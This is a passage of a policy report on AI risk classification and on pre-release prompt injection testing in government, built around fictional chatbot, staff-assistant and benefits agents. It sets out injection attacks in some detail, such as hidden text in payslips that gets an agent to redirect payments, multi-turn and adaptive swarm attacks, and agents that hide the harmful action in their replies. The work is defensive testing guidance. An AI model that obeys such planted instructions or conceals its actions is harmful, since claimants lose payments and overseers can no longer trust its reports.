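The General Services Administration (GSA), which supplies technology to other federal agencies, sorts its own AI into tiers by how closely it is integrated with other systems. In *Strategies for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Whitman, 2025), tier 1 covers uses of a general chatbot, including public-facing pilots. Tier 2 covers programs that call a model directly, including agents that chain tasks together for contracting officers. Tier 3 covers high-impact applications and AI built into existing tools.

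A higher tier doesn't necessarily mean more risk. Tier 3 contains both the face-matching software that verifies people's identities for Login.gov and a feature that routes help-desk tickets. The tier also doesn't depend on what a system can read. A staff assistant would probably be in tier 1 if employees reached it through GSA's own chatbot, and in tier 3 if it came with their office software. The tiers are more useful for planning than for deciding what to test. GSA's safety team reviews every request to use AI.

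In Western Australia, an agency must assess itself against the state's AI Assurance Framework when it first buys or uses an AI solution, or uses one for a new purpose. The WA Government gives the example of a health official who wants a chatbot to answer simple questions about a disease outbreak. It rates this as high risk because of what the public might type in and what the chatbot might tell them. The chatbot makes no decisions about anyone, so it would probably not meet the high-impact test.

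The European Union's AI Act sorts systems mainly by purpose. It bans some practices, imposes extensive duties on high-risk uses, requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI, and leaves most other uses alone. The high-risk uses include evaluating people's eligibility for essential public benefits and granting, reducing or withdrawing those benefits. As in the United States, the rules allow exceptions. A listed system can fall outside the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, unless it profiles people.

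Most of the bans have applied since February 2025. The high-risk duties were due to follow in August 2026, but a recent amendment postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to listed uses such as benefits, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products.

### The three agents under each scheme

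The table gives the most likely result for each of the fictional agency's systems. Several entries are judgment calls that a real agency might make differently.

| Scheme | Agent A, public chatbot | Agent B, staff assistant | Agent C, benefits agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-impact test | No | Probably not | Probably yes |
| FIPS 199 confidentiality | Low, or moderate if chat logs count | High | High |
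| Lethal trifecta | Two of three: no private data | Two, or all three if answers can include links or images | All three |
| Rule of Two | Passes | Passes only if no data can get out | Needs approval for each change |
| GSA tier | 1 | 1 or 3, depending on the product | 2 or 3 |
| Western Australia | High, going by the health example | Depends on the self-assessment | Depends on the self-assessment |
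| EU AI Act | Must make clear that it is AI | Probably no special duties | Probably high-risk |

Agent A only answers questions, but it counts as having two of the three capabilities because the user of a public chatbot may be the attacker, and any reply can then carry data out. Willison had no reason to worry about replies to the user because he was writing for people who want to protect their own data. A is protected only because it has no private data to disclose. If someone adds an internal spreadsheet to its collection by mistake, A has all three capabilities.

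Agent B is hard to classify. If the agency argues that B only finds evidence, the high-impact rules don't require it to be tested before release. Yet B has the highest rating for confidentiality, and it reads letters from strangers.

B's exposure depends on whether its chat window loads images from the web, which no inventory records. If it does, B has all three parts of the trifecta. If the window shows only plain text, an injected instruction has no obvious way to send a case note outside the agency, but a software update could add image loading overnight. The trifecta also doesn't cover one of B's main risks, which is that a curious employee looks up a neighbour. The employee can do this without injecting anything, and the remedy is to limit which notes each caseworker can retrieve.

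Nearly everyone would call Agent C risky, but the schemes lead to different safeguards. An agency might decide that there is enough human oversight because a caseworker already makes the final award. Under the Rule of Two, someone also has to approve each change before C makes it. The difference matters if the dishonest adviser tries to redirect a payment, because a caseworker checking the size of an award may never look at the bank account number.

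### Choosing between impact and exposure

Sorting by impact protects people from harms that don't involve an attacker. If Agent C misreads payslips, claimants need accurate software and a way to appeal, and counting C's capabilities won't give them either. The test is also fairly easy to apply. A benefits manager knows which decisions a system feeds without understanding how it retrieves documents, and the answer usually stays the same when the supplier changes the model. Sorting by impact also lets an agency concentrate its reviewers on a small share of its systems.

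The questions in an exposure-based scheme have more factual answers. An engineer can check who is able to add documents to an index, which files the service account can open and where the output can go, without having to interpret the word "principal". Testers can also use the answers to decide where to plant an injection and where to look for leaked data. But the answers go out of date whenever someone connects a new tool. The scheme is also a crude measure of severity, since an index of staff phone numbers and an index of case notes both count as private data. And many of the most useful agents will have all three capabilities, so counting capabilities is a poor way to rank them.

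Exposure is the better guide to whether a system needs tests for prompt injection and data leakage. The FIPS 199 rating can then help agencies decide how thorough the tests should be, and high-impact status can govern the safeguards for the decisions themselves. Agencies don't have to wait for OMB to change its rules, because Vought describes the required practices as an initial baseline and encourages agencies to develop their own. The benefits agency could require an injection test for any system that combines private data with text from outsiders, which would include B whether or not anyone called it high-impact.

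## What the rules require before release, and what they leave out

US agencies must test a high-impact AI system before releasing it, but OMB's current rules don't name any attack that agencies must test for. Memorandum M-25-21 covers pre-release testing in two sentences. British and Irish officials have written much more about such testing, but they also let each public body decide what counts as a pass.

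### The testing clause

In the first of those sentences, Vought tells agencies to develop tests and risk plans that "reflect expected real-world outcomes", and to identify the benefits they expect from the AI. The second sentence applies to agencies without access to the source code, model or data, as is usual for buyers of commercial products. These agencies must use other methods, "such as querying the AI service and observing the outputs", or giving evaluation data to the vendor and getting the results back.

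"Such as" means these two methods are only examples. Querying the service suits prompt injection well, because most attackers also see only what goes in and what comes out. Sending test data to the vendor is less useful, because the vendor would probably run it without the agency's own documents and permissions. The results would then be little help in judging whether a letter in Agent B's index can get B to disclose a case note. The vendor would also have a copy of the attacks and could fix those without fixing the underlying weakness. How much testing a vendor has to allow depends on the contract.

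Vought doesn't mention attacks in the clause, set a minimum number of attempts or a pass mark, or say who should run the tests. Suppose Agent C's developers give it 500 genuine payslips, find that it copies the income correctly from 490 of them, and estimate how many hours it will save. They have tested a real-world outcome and identified a benefit, so they could fairly report that testing is complete, even though nobody has tried a payslip with hidden text.

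The rule can also be read more strictly. Some claimants and advisers will be dishonest, so attempts to manipulate C should be expected in real-world use, and Vought lists manipulation among the things that create risk. The stricter reading makes more sense for a benefits agency, but an official who preferred the narrower one wouldn't clearly be breaking the rule.

Under a separate requirement, agencies must monitor high-impact systems after release and, where feasible, test for harm to "the performance and security of AI functionality". Agencies therefore have a clearer duty to look for security problems after release than before it.

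### Who reviews the system and who accepts the risk

Before deployment, the agency must also complete an impact assessment. It covers the system's purpose, data quality, costs, and possible effects on privacy and civil rights, as well as when the agency will reassess the system. Someone in the agency who wasn't involved in developing the system then reviews the assessment. The reviewer's comments go to the official who signs to accept the risk.

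The reviewer doesn't have to know anything about security. The assessment must summarise the data used in testing, but Vought doesn't list the test results among the required contents. An official could therefore accept the risk of Agent C without seeing an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that reach a goal defined in advance.

Vought wants agencies to place this decision at the "lowest appropriate level", ideally with someone accountable for the results of the work. For Agent C, that is probably a benefits manager. This makes some sense, because the manager would have to answer for any wrong payments, but the manager may also have a backlog of cases that C is supposed to clear.

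### Pilots, waivers and the April deadline

Pilots are exempt from these minimum practices if they meet four conditions:

- the pilot is limited in scale and duration
- the chief AI officer has certified it, and the agency tracks the certification centrally
- when possible, people who may interact with the AI can opt in or out, with enough notice to make an informed choice
- the agency applies the minimum practices where practicable

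Vought doesn't say how large or long a "limited" pilot can be. The exemption is reasonable when the main danger is that the AI makes mistakes, because a small trial limits how many people they can harm. It works less well for prompt injection, because one claimant's upload could reach every case that C's service account can open, including those of people who opted out of the pilot or never heard of it.

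In NCSC-IE's chatbot scenario, by contrast, the department completes its adversarial tests and brings in an outside red team (people who deliberately try to make a system fail) before the first caseworkers pilot the chatbot.

Agencies can also waive a practice, but only if the chief AI officer determines in writing, based on a risk assessment of the specific system, that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or interfere unacceptably with critical operations. The officer can't delegate the decision, must recertify the waiver every year, and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary with the reasons. The National Archives is stricter and allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

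An agency that wants to delay testing will usually find it easier to run a pilot than to use a waiver, because it doesn't have to publish a justification for a pilot.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document that they followed the minimum practices for their high-impact uses, and they had to stop using any AI that didn't comply. FedScoop later asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Labor Department, NASA, Veterans Affairs and the EPA were among the agencies that had met the requirements. Others still had work to finish, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely.

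FedScoop also found that several agencies changed their public inventories around that time, adding detail or removing the high-impact label from some uses. The deadline gave officials a reason to read the definition more carefully, so these changes weren't necessarily evasion. But once an agency removes the label, it no longer has to test the system.

### What agencies reported about testing

AI Analytics shows how agencies answered the risk management questions for the 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory. Agencies answered in their own words, so AI Analytics sorts the answers into standard categories in its register.

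| Practice | Established | In progress | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | 45 | 82 | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 318 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | 318 |

According to the register's introduction, about seven in ten agencies gave no answer, but its figures count uses rather than agencies, so a single large agency can greatly affect them.

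OMB requires answers only for uses that are fully deployed, so the 318 blanks don't show that agencies failed to test 318 systems. Each of the eight practices the register covers has 317 or 318 blanks, which suggests that agencies skipped the whole group of questions rather than avoiding the one about testing.

The Department of Veterans Affairs, which has nearly half of the high-impact uses, may account for many of the blanks. The computer scientist Sorelle Friedler told FedScoop that the department had published more about its risk management the year before. She thought it might still be taking the same care without describing it, but said she was now much less confident that it was.

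The 82 uses with testing "in progress" are also hard to interpret. If those systems were already deployed, people were using them before agencies had finished "pre-deployment" testing. But agencies first published their inventories around January, when they still had until April to comply, and some may have volunteered answers about systems they hadn't released. OMB last updated the combined file on April 14, according to Government Executive (2026), so it may include answers from both before and after the deadline.

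Agencies reported that they had finished testing about one in ten high-impact uses. The question is multiple choice and covers only whether testing took place, so a "yes" could refer to the 500 payslips or to a month of attacks by specialists.

### What security authorization adds

The separate authorization to operate (ATO) process helps with Agents A and B, because an information system needs authorization even if nobody considers it high-impact. Assessors also look beyond the model to user accounts and connections to other systems. They might notice, for example, that Agent C's service account can open every claimant's file.

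Assessors choose from SP 800-53, a large NIST catalogue of security controls. NIST says its controls manage AI risks with methods similar to those used for any other software. These methods cover passwords, permissions and logs well enough. Whether anyone tests for prompt injection, for example by hiding an instruction in a payslip, depends on how much the assessor knows about language models.

Vought gave agencies 270 days, until late December 2025, to review their cybersecurity policies, including how they authorize AI, and update them where necessary. He left the details to each agency.

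NIST's planned overlays could give assessors more specific instructions. An overlay can change a control, add guidance or fill in a value that the catalogue leaves open. NIST could, for instance, turn a general control on security testing into a requirement to test for indirect prompt injection at fixed intervals. NIST plans to draw on its own classification of attacks on AI, and proposes five overlays:

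| Planned overlay | Most relevant to | Published by October 20, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants built on language models | Agents A and B | No draft |
| Single agents | Agent C | No draft |
| Groups of agents | None of the three | No draft |
| Predictive AI | None of the three | Annotated outline |
| Controls for AI developers | Companies that supply the models | No draft |

NIST published a concept paper for the whole project in August 2025 and the outline for predictive AI in January 2026. It asked for comments on the outline by mid-February for use in a first public draft. Predictive AI is generally less exposed to prompt injection than a chatbot. The project page listed no publication dates for the other volumes, so an agency planning to release an assistant in 2027 can't count on having an overlay by then.

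### The gaps in OMB's privacy guidance

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined whether OMB's guidance does enough to protect personal data. For *OMB Action Needed to Address Privacy-Related Gaps in Federal Guidance* (2026), it convened a panel of experts and compared the guidance with ten privacy challenges the experts had identified. OMB had given direction on the skills federal staff need and on how to expand the use of AI while protecting privacy, but it had not fully addressed the other eight challenges.

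The experts worried that AI could reveal sensitive information from raw data. They also said agencies lack the technology to build in proper privacy protections, and that altering or removing data to protect people may make a system perform worse. GAO added that OMB doesn't specify which known privacy risks agencies should consider when writing their policies.

Vought's memorandum has one sentence about leaks from models, which advises agencies to assess the risk that a model will reveal sensitive details of the data used to develop it. But Agent B's case notes come from its index, not the model's training data, so an agency could follow this advice fully and still not test for B's most serious leak.

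GAO recommended that OMB address the gaps by updating its guidance or by helping agencies share what they have learned, perhaps through the council of chief AI officers. OMB didn't comment on the draft report. GAO's findings show that an agency can't rely on OMB for a list of leaks to look for. GAO compared documents and did not test any systems, so it didn't measure how often agencies leak data.

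### The British and Irish guidance

In the UK, a network of testers from different departments published a trial version of a shared testing framework in June 2025. One of its nine modules covers robustness and adversarial attacks. Boban (2025), in *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, lists "checks for data leakage" among the security tests, recommends trying adversarial prompts on systems that generate text, and warns that someone could trick a chatbot into revealing confidential information.

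A British team is meant to finish by writing a report that recommends releasing the system, releasing it with conditions, or doing more work. If the team can't fix a safety or ethical problem, the officials responsible must explicitly accept it. Boban sets no general pass mark, and his numbers are illustrations. In one sample report, a system meets its 90% accuracy target but has two security vulnerabilities. He describes only one of them, an SQL injection bug rather than a prompt injection flaw.

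Boban calls the framework a living tool, not a checklist, but he expects adequate testing before any AI system is deployed, with the most thorough tests for systems that could do the most harm. Agents A and B would both need some testing under this principle, while M-25-21 probably requires none for either.

NCSC-IE is more specific about attacks. Its advisory guidelines consist mostly of questions for public bodies to ask themselves. One is whether the test plan covers prompt injection, jailbreak attempts and "training or context extraction", where these are relevant. Context extraction means getting a system to reveal the contents of its prompt, which for Agent B would include the retrieved case notes. Others are whether the body has completed a red-team exercise or independent verification, and whether it has tested a way to shut the system down safely.

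The Irish guidelines don't set a pass mark either, but they tell each body to define its readiness criteria before testing starts and to get formal sign-off against them. The order is important because an agency that already knows 4% of attacks succeeded may find it easy to decide that anything under 5% is acceptable.

| | US memorandum M-25-21 | UK framework | Irish guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
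| Status | Binding on agencies | Guidance that departments can adapt | Advisory |
| Systems to test | High-impact uses | All AI, according to risk | All AI, according to risk |
| Prompt injection | Not in the testing clause | Covered through adversarial prompts | Named |
| Data leakage | Not in the testing clause | Named | Named as extraction |
| Pass mark | None | Teams set their own targets | Each body sets criteria before testing |
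| Independent check | A reviewer inside the agency | Possible outside audit for high-risk systems | Red team or independent verification |

The binding rule has the least to say about attacks. An American agency could adopt the Irish questions tomorrow, but it doesn't have to.

### Should everyone run the same tests?

CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025), a blog post introducing the British framework, gives reasons for leaving so much open. It argues that there is no single way to test AI and that not every project needs every test. A chatbot can fail in very different ways from a model that predicts demand for a service.

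NCSC-IE illustrates this with two scenarios. In one, about 500 staff get a browser-based assistant that can read only what they type or upload. The department checks the vendor's security documents, trains staff to inspect files before uploading them, and runs a four-week pilot. In the other, a public chatbot undergoes a full set of adversarial tests and independent red-teaming. Requiring the same testing for the staff assistant would be wasteful, and a small public body might give up on the project and leave its staff to use unapproved tools.

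Fixed tests also go out of date. Ye and colleagues found that models that resist a standard injection can still fail against one that is worded differently. If a government had written the standard injection into its rules, agencies would have passed systems that the differently worded one could easily break. Vendors might also train their models on a published test. Vought advises agencies to check for this when they buy AI.

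Flexibility also has drawbacks. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, points out that agencies now carry more of the responsibility for building their own safeguards. Well-funded agencies may manage, but smaller ones may struggle, including some whose tools most affect people with low incomes.

The other problem is that nobody can compare the results. One agency might type 20 attacks into a chat box, while another spends a month planting instructions in documents, and both would give the same answer in the inventory. Vought wants agencies to reuse each other's assessments of AI performance, but an agency can't safely do that without knowing what the other one tested.

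OMB could deal with much of this by standardising the reports and leaving the choice of attacks to agencies. Each report could state which routes into the system the testers tried, how many attempts they made and how many succeeded, along with the model version, the date and the criteria set beforehand. The success rates still wouldn't be strictly comparable, since 2% for weak attacks may be worse than 10% for strong ones, but readers could at least see how the attacks differed.

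A reporting rule wouldn't help a small agency with no one who can write the attacks. Such an agency would need ready-made tests, such as those in Singapore's Starter Kit for applications built on language models, or testers borrowed from a larger agency.

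## How a prompt injection test is designed and run

In a prompt injection test, testers put hostile text wherever an outsider could put it and check whether the system does what the outsider wanted. For Agent A, the public chatbot, testers mostly type into a chat box. Agent C takes more preparation because the attack arrives inside a claimant's document and the damage occurs in a case file.

The most detailed official instructions are in the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). These voluntary guidelines draw on tests by more than 30 companies. They deal mainly with applications that produce text, so a test of C needs some additions.

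### The attacker's access and goals

The testers begin by describing the attacker, such as the dishonest adviser who prepares a claimant's paperwork. He can put any text into a payslip, and if he has forty clients, he can try at least forty times. He can't see C's system prompt or tool definitions. He wants C to replace the client's bank account number with his own, preferably without the client noticing.

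Testers have to decide how much to assume an attacker knows. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which attackers could read the whole conversation before the injection and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. Few real attackers know that much, so the researchers treat their success rates as an upper bound for attacks that must succeed in a single turn.

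In a release test, testers can reasonably assume that the attacker knows a lot about the system, because a former caseworker might know C's tools well and the agency may have to publish the system prompt under a freedom-of-information law. They should record this assumption next to the success rate.

### A copy full of fake claimants

Next the testers build a copy of C. It needs the same model version, system prompt, guardrails and permissions as the system the agency plans to release, or the results won't apply to that system. Everything the copy can access should be fake. The testers fill its database with invented claimants, connect the payment tool to a dummy account system and send outgoing email to a mailbox they control. The tools still have to return realistic results, because C's next step depends on them. Canaries in the other claimants' files will show whether C has disclosed anything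 from those files.

Researchers build their test environments in much the same way. AgentDojo, a free test suite from ETH Zurich, simulates the tools of an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. The US government publishes an extended version, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, which fixes some of the original's bugs. An agency could borrow the code, but it would have to write its own tasks, since neither version simulates a benefits office.

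Before attacking, the testers run ordinary payslips through the copy and record how many C handles correctly. They need this figure to tell an attack's effects from C's everyday mistakes.

### Goals that a program can check

The test needs a specific outcome that a program can check, such as whether the account number in claimant 17's record now matches the adviser's, because "C behaves badly" is too vague to test. The program compares the database before and after each run, and searches the log of tool calls in case C changed the number and then changed it back. It should also check the other claimants' files, because an attack may affect more records than the tester intended.

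*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) scored tool calls with a program of this kind. An agent's response gets 0.4 points for calling the tool the attacker wants. The other 0.6 is divided among the tool's arguments, the values it receives, such as an account number. If the agent gets two of a tool's three arguments right, the score is about 0.82. Only a score above 0.99 counts as a successful attack.

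Partial scores help an automated attacker tell a near miss from a complete failure. An agency should be stricter about near misses than the researchers were. If C changes a claimant's bank details but gets one digit wrong, the claimant still isn't paid, even though the money doesn't reach the adviser.

After a successful attack, C's reply may look normal, thanking the claimant for the payslip without mentioning the bank account. The competition therefore scored actions and replies separately. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a judge model graded whether the final reply hid this from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the criteria in about half of those, so the published attack success rate was 8.5%. The benefits agency should care more about the 16%, because a redirected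 payment is a failure whether or not C mentions it.

A program can't easily decide whether some attack goals have been met, such as getting Agent A to give a claimant misleading advice, so testers use a judge model or a person. The scoring method can change the result. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injection, a judge model counted 19.6% of attacks as successful, while automatic checks of the same kind of runs counted 15.4%.

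Methods of judging test results differ most on partial successes. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) compares two ways of judging 14,560 runs of one agent. The shares of runs judged full successes were almost the same, at 5.6% and 5.3%, but one method classed 2.0% of runs as partial compliance and the other 7.3%. IMDA recommends that human experts check a sample of a judge model's decisions.

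The Starter Kit also tells testers to measure how well the system does its normal job under attack. An agent can refuse the attacker's instruction and still fail to complete the user's task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had one of the lowest attack success rates in *INFUSE*, at 8.4%, but its score on users' tasks fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when the data contained injections. If C stopped processing a claim whenever it found a suspicious sentence, a landlord could delay a tenant's payment by adding one to the tenancy agreement.

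### Assembling the attacks

Testers usually sort attacks by how they reach the system. The table shows how this works for C.

| Family | Route into Agent C | What the testers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The claimant's own messages | Whether C puts the user's orders above the system prompt |
| Indirect, in a file | Visible or hidden text in a payslip or tenancy agreement | Whether C treats evidence as instructions |
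| Indirect, in email or web pages | None, because C reads neither | Nothing about C, but Agent B needs this test for letters and emails |
| Multi-turn | Several harmless messages or uploads before the attack | Whether C's resistance weakens during a long conversation |
| Other languages | The same attacks in another language or a mixture | Whether the guardrails work outside English |

The wording varies within each family. The techniques in the Starter Kit include odd spellings and codes, role-play, emotional pressure, and burying an instruction in a long text. IMDA's method pairs each technique with each goal, so five goals and eight techniques give 40 test cases. In one of its case studies, the testing company AIDX used 68 questions about sensitive subjects to generate 680 hostile prompts for a customer service chatbot, and combined them with ten attack techniques.

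A mixture of attack types matters because models have learned to resist the crudest attacks. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) planted injections in synthetic documents that models used to write compliance paperwork. Attacks succeeded 89.7% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5. Attacks that told Sonnet 5 to override its instructions never worked, so it would have scored perfectly on a test set made up entirely of them. Attempts to extract data worked only 2% of the time, and most of its failures came from other kinds of injection.

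Subtler attacks change how an agent does its task without giving it a new one. For example, a payslip might contain a note that overtime doesn't count as income, and C would carry on as usual but record the wrong amount. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) reports success rates for such tampering from 11.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for DeepSeek V3.1. A defence called spotlighting, which marks untrusted text in the prompt, lowered these rates only to 8.1% and 22.1%. To catch this attack, the agency's program has to compare the income C records with the true figure, as well as watch for forbidden tool calls.

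The attacker's goal also affects what a test measures. Kurakin and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers harmless goals, such as getting a tutoring assistant to log someone's blood pressure. If the goal were to delete every file, a model might refuse because it recognised the action as dangerous, even though the injection had otherwise worked. In real use, C can't recognise an injection from the action alone, because changing a bank account is part of its job.

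### Running each attack many times

The same attack can fail on one attempt and succeed on another because a model's output varies from run to run. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured this effect in January 2025 in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The average success rate across five attack goals was 57% when testers tried each attack once and 80% when they tried each one 25 times.

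If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Real systems don't follow this formula closely. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on a benchmark from the AI security company Gray Swan, a strong attack got through Claude Opus 4.5 on 4.7% of single attempts. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. The most likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to break than others, so extra attempts on them rarely succeed. An agency therefore has to measure the success rate over repeated attempts, and should choose a number of attempts that matches the attacker. For the adviser with forty clients, forty is a reasonable start.

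Testers should also report each goal separately. The five goals in CAISI's average ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. CAISI notes that some were far easier to achieve than others and that their consequences differed just as widely. If C's testers averaged the results for "change the phone number" and "change the bank account", a reassuring figure could hide a serious weakness in the second.

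### From a successful attack to its cause

IMDA's method starts with output testing, which checks the application's outputs without examining its internal components. When an output test fails, testers use component testing to find the cause. They can test one component on its own, or switch it off and see how the whole system changes.

Suppose the adviser's payslip gets C to change the account number in 6 of 40 runs. The testers first send the payslip's text straight to the guardrail. Many guardrails give each text a score and block anything above a threshold. If the payslip scores 0.6 and the threshold is 0.8, the developers could lower the threshold, but they would have to check how many genuine payslips this blocks. If it scores close to zero, the guardrail doesn't detect the attack, and lowering the threshold won't help much. The guardrail may also never have received the text during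 the runs, because it screens only what claimants type.

They then run the payslip with the guardrail switched off. If the attack still succeeds in about 6 of 40 runs, the guardrail offers no measurable protection against it. They can also repeat the runs with C limited to proposing changes, to confirm that a successful injection no longer moves the payment.

Component tests are useful even when the outputs look fine. C may have ignored a hidden instruction only because the software that extracts text from PDFs dropped the last page, which contained it. An update to that software could restore the page, and the attack might then succeed.

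The Starter Kit describes indirect injection more briefly than direct attacks. Testers map every outside source the application reads, plant a few documents with hidden instructions, and then make ordinary requests that cause the application to read them. If they can't reproduce the whole path from the source to the application, they can insert the planted text where the application would normally put retrieved material. IMDA says this guidance should inform cybersecurity testing, not replace it. For C, most of the effort should go into the planted documents.

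Agencies should also be careful with one of IMDA's examples, which suggests that hostile prompts may be less of a concern for a medical chatbot because only staff use it. An agency that applied the same reasoning to Agent B would overlook the letters from outsiders in its index. The Starter Kit recommends simple tests even where a risk seems minor, but an agency in a hurry might read only the example and miss that advice.

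Once the developers have fixed the problem, the payslip becomes a regression test, which the agency repeats after every change to check that the old fault hasn't returned. The testers save the file, the starting state of the database and the program that checks whether the goal was met. They add a few reworded versions, so that the developers can't pass by blocking one sentence, and some genuine payslips that the fix must not block.

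One run of a regression test isn't enough. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models, many failed the second time. If an attack works half the time, a single run has a 50% chance of missing it, while five independent runs have only about a 3% chance of all missing it.

### What fixed attacks miss

So far the testers have used a fixed set of prewritten attacks. This is the natural choice for a small agency, but a real attacker can study the system and adapt.

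CAISI's experiment shows how large the difference can be. The testers used AgentDojo with an agent built on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models then available. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Working with red teamers from what is now the UK's AI Security Institute, the testers wrote new attacks for this model using a random selection of the office tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time on office tasks they had set aside, which showed that it hadn't simply been fitted to the tasks used to develop it. It also worked in the travel, Slack and banking settings, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need to know a target in detail.

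That model is now more than two years old, and newer ones resist prompt injection much better. Kurakin and colleagues report that by mid-2025 the fixed attacks in the early test suites no longer worked on the leading models. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. Fewer than 1% of the attacks that human competitors developed against other models work on some recent Gemini and Claude models.

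To find out whether these results meant the problem was solved, Kurakin and colleagues built 100 scenarios and an automated attacker made up of 16 AI agents in eight teams. Each agent proposes an injection, sees how the target responds and tries again, up to 20 times. The agents share notes and can copy the best attempts. The table shows how many scenarios the agents broke when the strongest attacker model, Gemini 4 Argon, controlled all 16.

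| Target model | Broken within 150 attempts | Broken within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

These rates don't predict how often attacks on finished products will succeed. The researchers switched off Google's separate defences, and the attacker could try hundreds of times and see a score after each attempt. In a smaller test with those defences on, a weaker attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 attempts.

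More worrying for testers, the result also depends on which model runs the attack. With any of the three Gemini Flash models directing them, the agents broke almost none of the scenarios on Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts. An agency that tested with an older attacker model would have reported a nearly perfect result for a system that a criminal with a newer model could have broken. Letting the strongest attacker save successful strategies from one scenario for the next also raised its success rate against Gemini 3.8 Flash from 66% to 95%.

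Researchers have found the same pattern with jailbreaks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests. The models blocked nearly all attacks that relied on fixed ways of disguising a request, and most successful attacks adapted to the model's replies.

### Searching for hidden instructions

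An automated tester can also look for routes into a system without trying to make an attack succeed. In *PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), an agent's data sources contain planted injections, and a program has to find them by asking the agent ordinary questions.

The program first lists the agent's tools and sources, then writes a separate question for each source that outsiders could have tampered with. For Agent B, it might ask for a summary of this week's letters and a quotation from each. Another model examines everything the agent did, including the passages it retrieved, for signs of a hidden instruction. The program then revises its questions, for example by asking about an earlier month. When it finds an injection, it temporarily blocks that route so that the search moves on to others. By default, it starts with five questions and runs ten rounds of revisions.

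In one AgentDojo test with Gemini 3.1 Pro, PI-Hunter identified 83% of the compromised sources, compared with 26% for a simpler automated tester. Defences made the search harder. With the PIGuard filter and an older Gemini model, PI-Hunter found only 19% of the planted instructions, and the simpler tester found none. He and colleagues haven't yet tried PI-Hunter on live systems.

These percentages measure the share of planted injections the program finds, so they aren't comparable with attack success rates. A found injection shows that text from a letter can reach B's prompt, but the testers still have to check whether B would obey it. The method suits an agency that doesn't know all the routes into its system, which is common when a department has added collections to an index over several years.

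### The case for fixed sets

Fixed sets are still useful because an agency can run one overnight, without specialists, and compare the results with last month's. Adaptive tests are hard to compare because each one takes a different course. They are also hard to repeat, since most researchers keep their attack programs private to prevent misuse. The only openly available program that Kurakin and colleagues could use for comparison succeeded in just 2 of 80 scenarios.

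Repeating the tests regularly is worthwhile because a newer or more capable model isn't always safer. In *INFUSE*, attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5 but only 8.4% against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. If a supplier replaced one model with another, even a small fixed set of tests might reveal the change.

How good the set is depends on where its attacks came from. After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues tried 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44–81% of the time on the others, while those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest, never worked on Opus 4.5. The researchers published 95 of the Qwen attacks, chosen because they didn't work on any closed model. An agency that used these to test an assistant built on GPT or Claude would therefore learn almost nothing from a perfect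 score, but it can ask the researchers to test the assistant against the full set.

| Method | What it finds best | What it costs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack set | Known attacks, and faults that return after a change | Little, once someone has built it | Misses attacks that suit this particular system |
| Automated attacker | Wordings that get past this system's defences | Thousands of model runs and specialist setup | Results depend on the attacking model |
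| Human red team | Unexpected routes and abuses of office procedure | Days or weeks of skilled work | Hard to repeat |

For C, a fixed set of tests should run after every change, and an automated attacker should test it before release. The scarce human testers can then focus on problems that need judgment. IMDA recommends mixing technical experts with people who know the subject and the users. A caseworker might know that nobody checks a change of address made on the last day of the month, which an AI specialist would be unlikely to guess.

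### Public red teaming

Few agencies employ anyone who is good at writing injections, and it is hard to know in advance who will be good at it. Gray Swan's competition dealt with this by letting anyone take part. Over about three weeks, 464 people competed for a share of $40,000 in prizes, making roughly 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. The prize money came to less than five dollars per successful attack, not including the cost of running the platform and the models.

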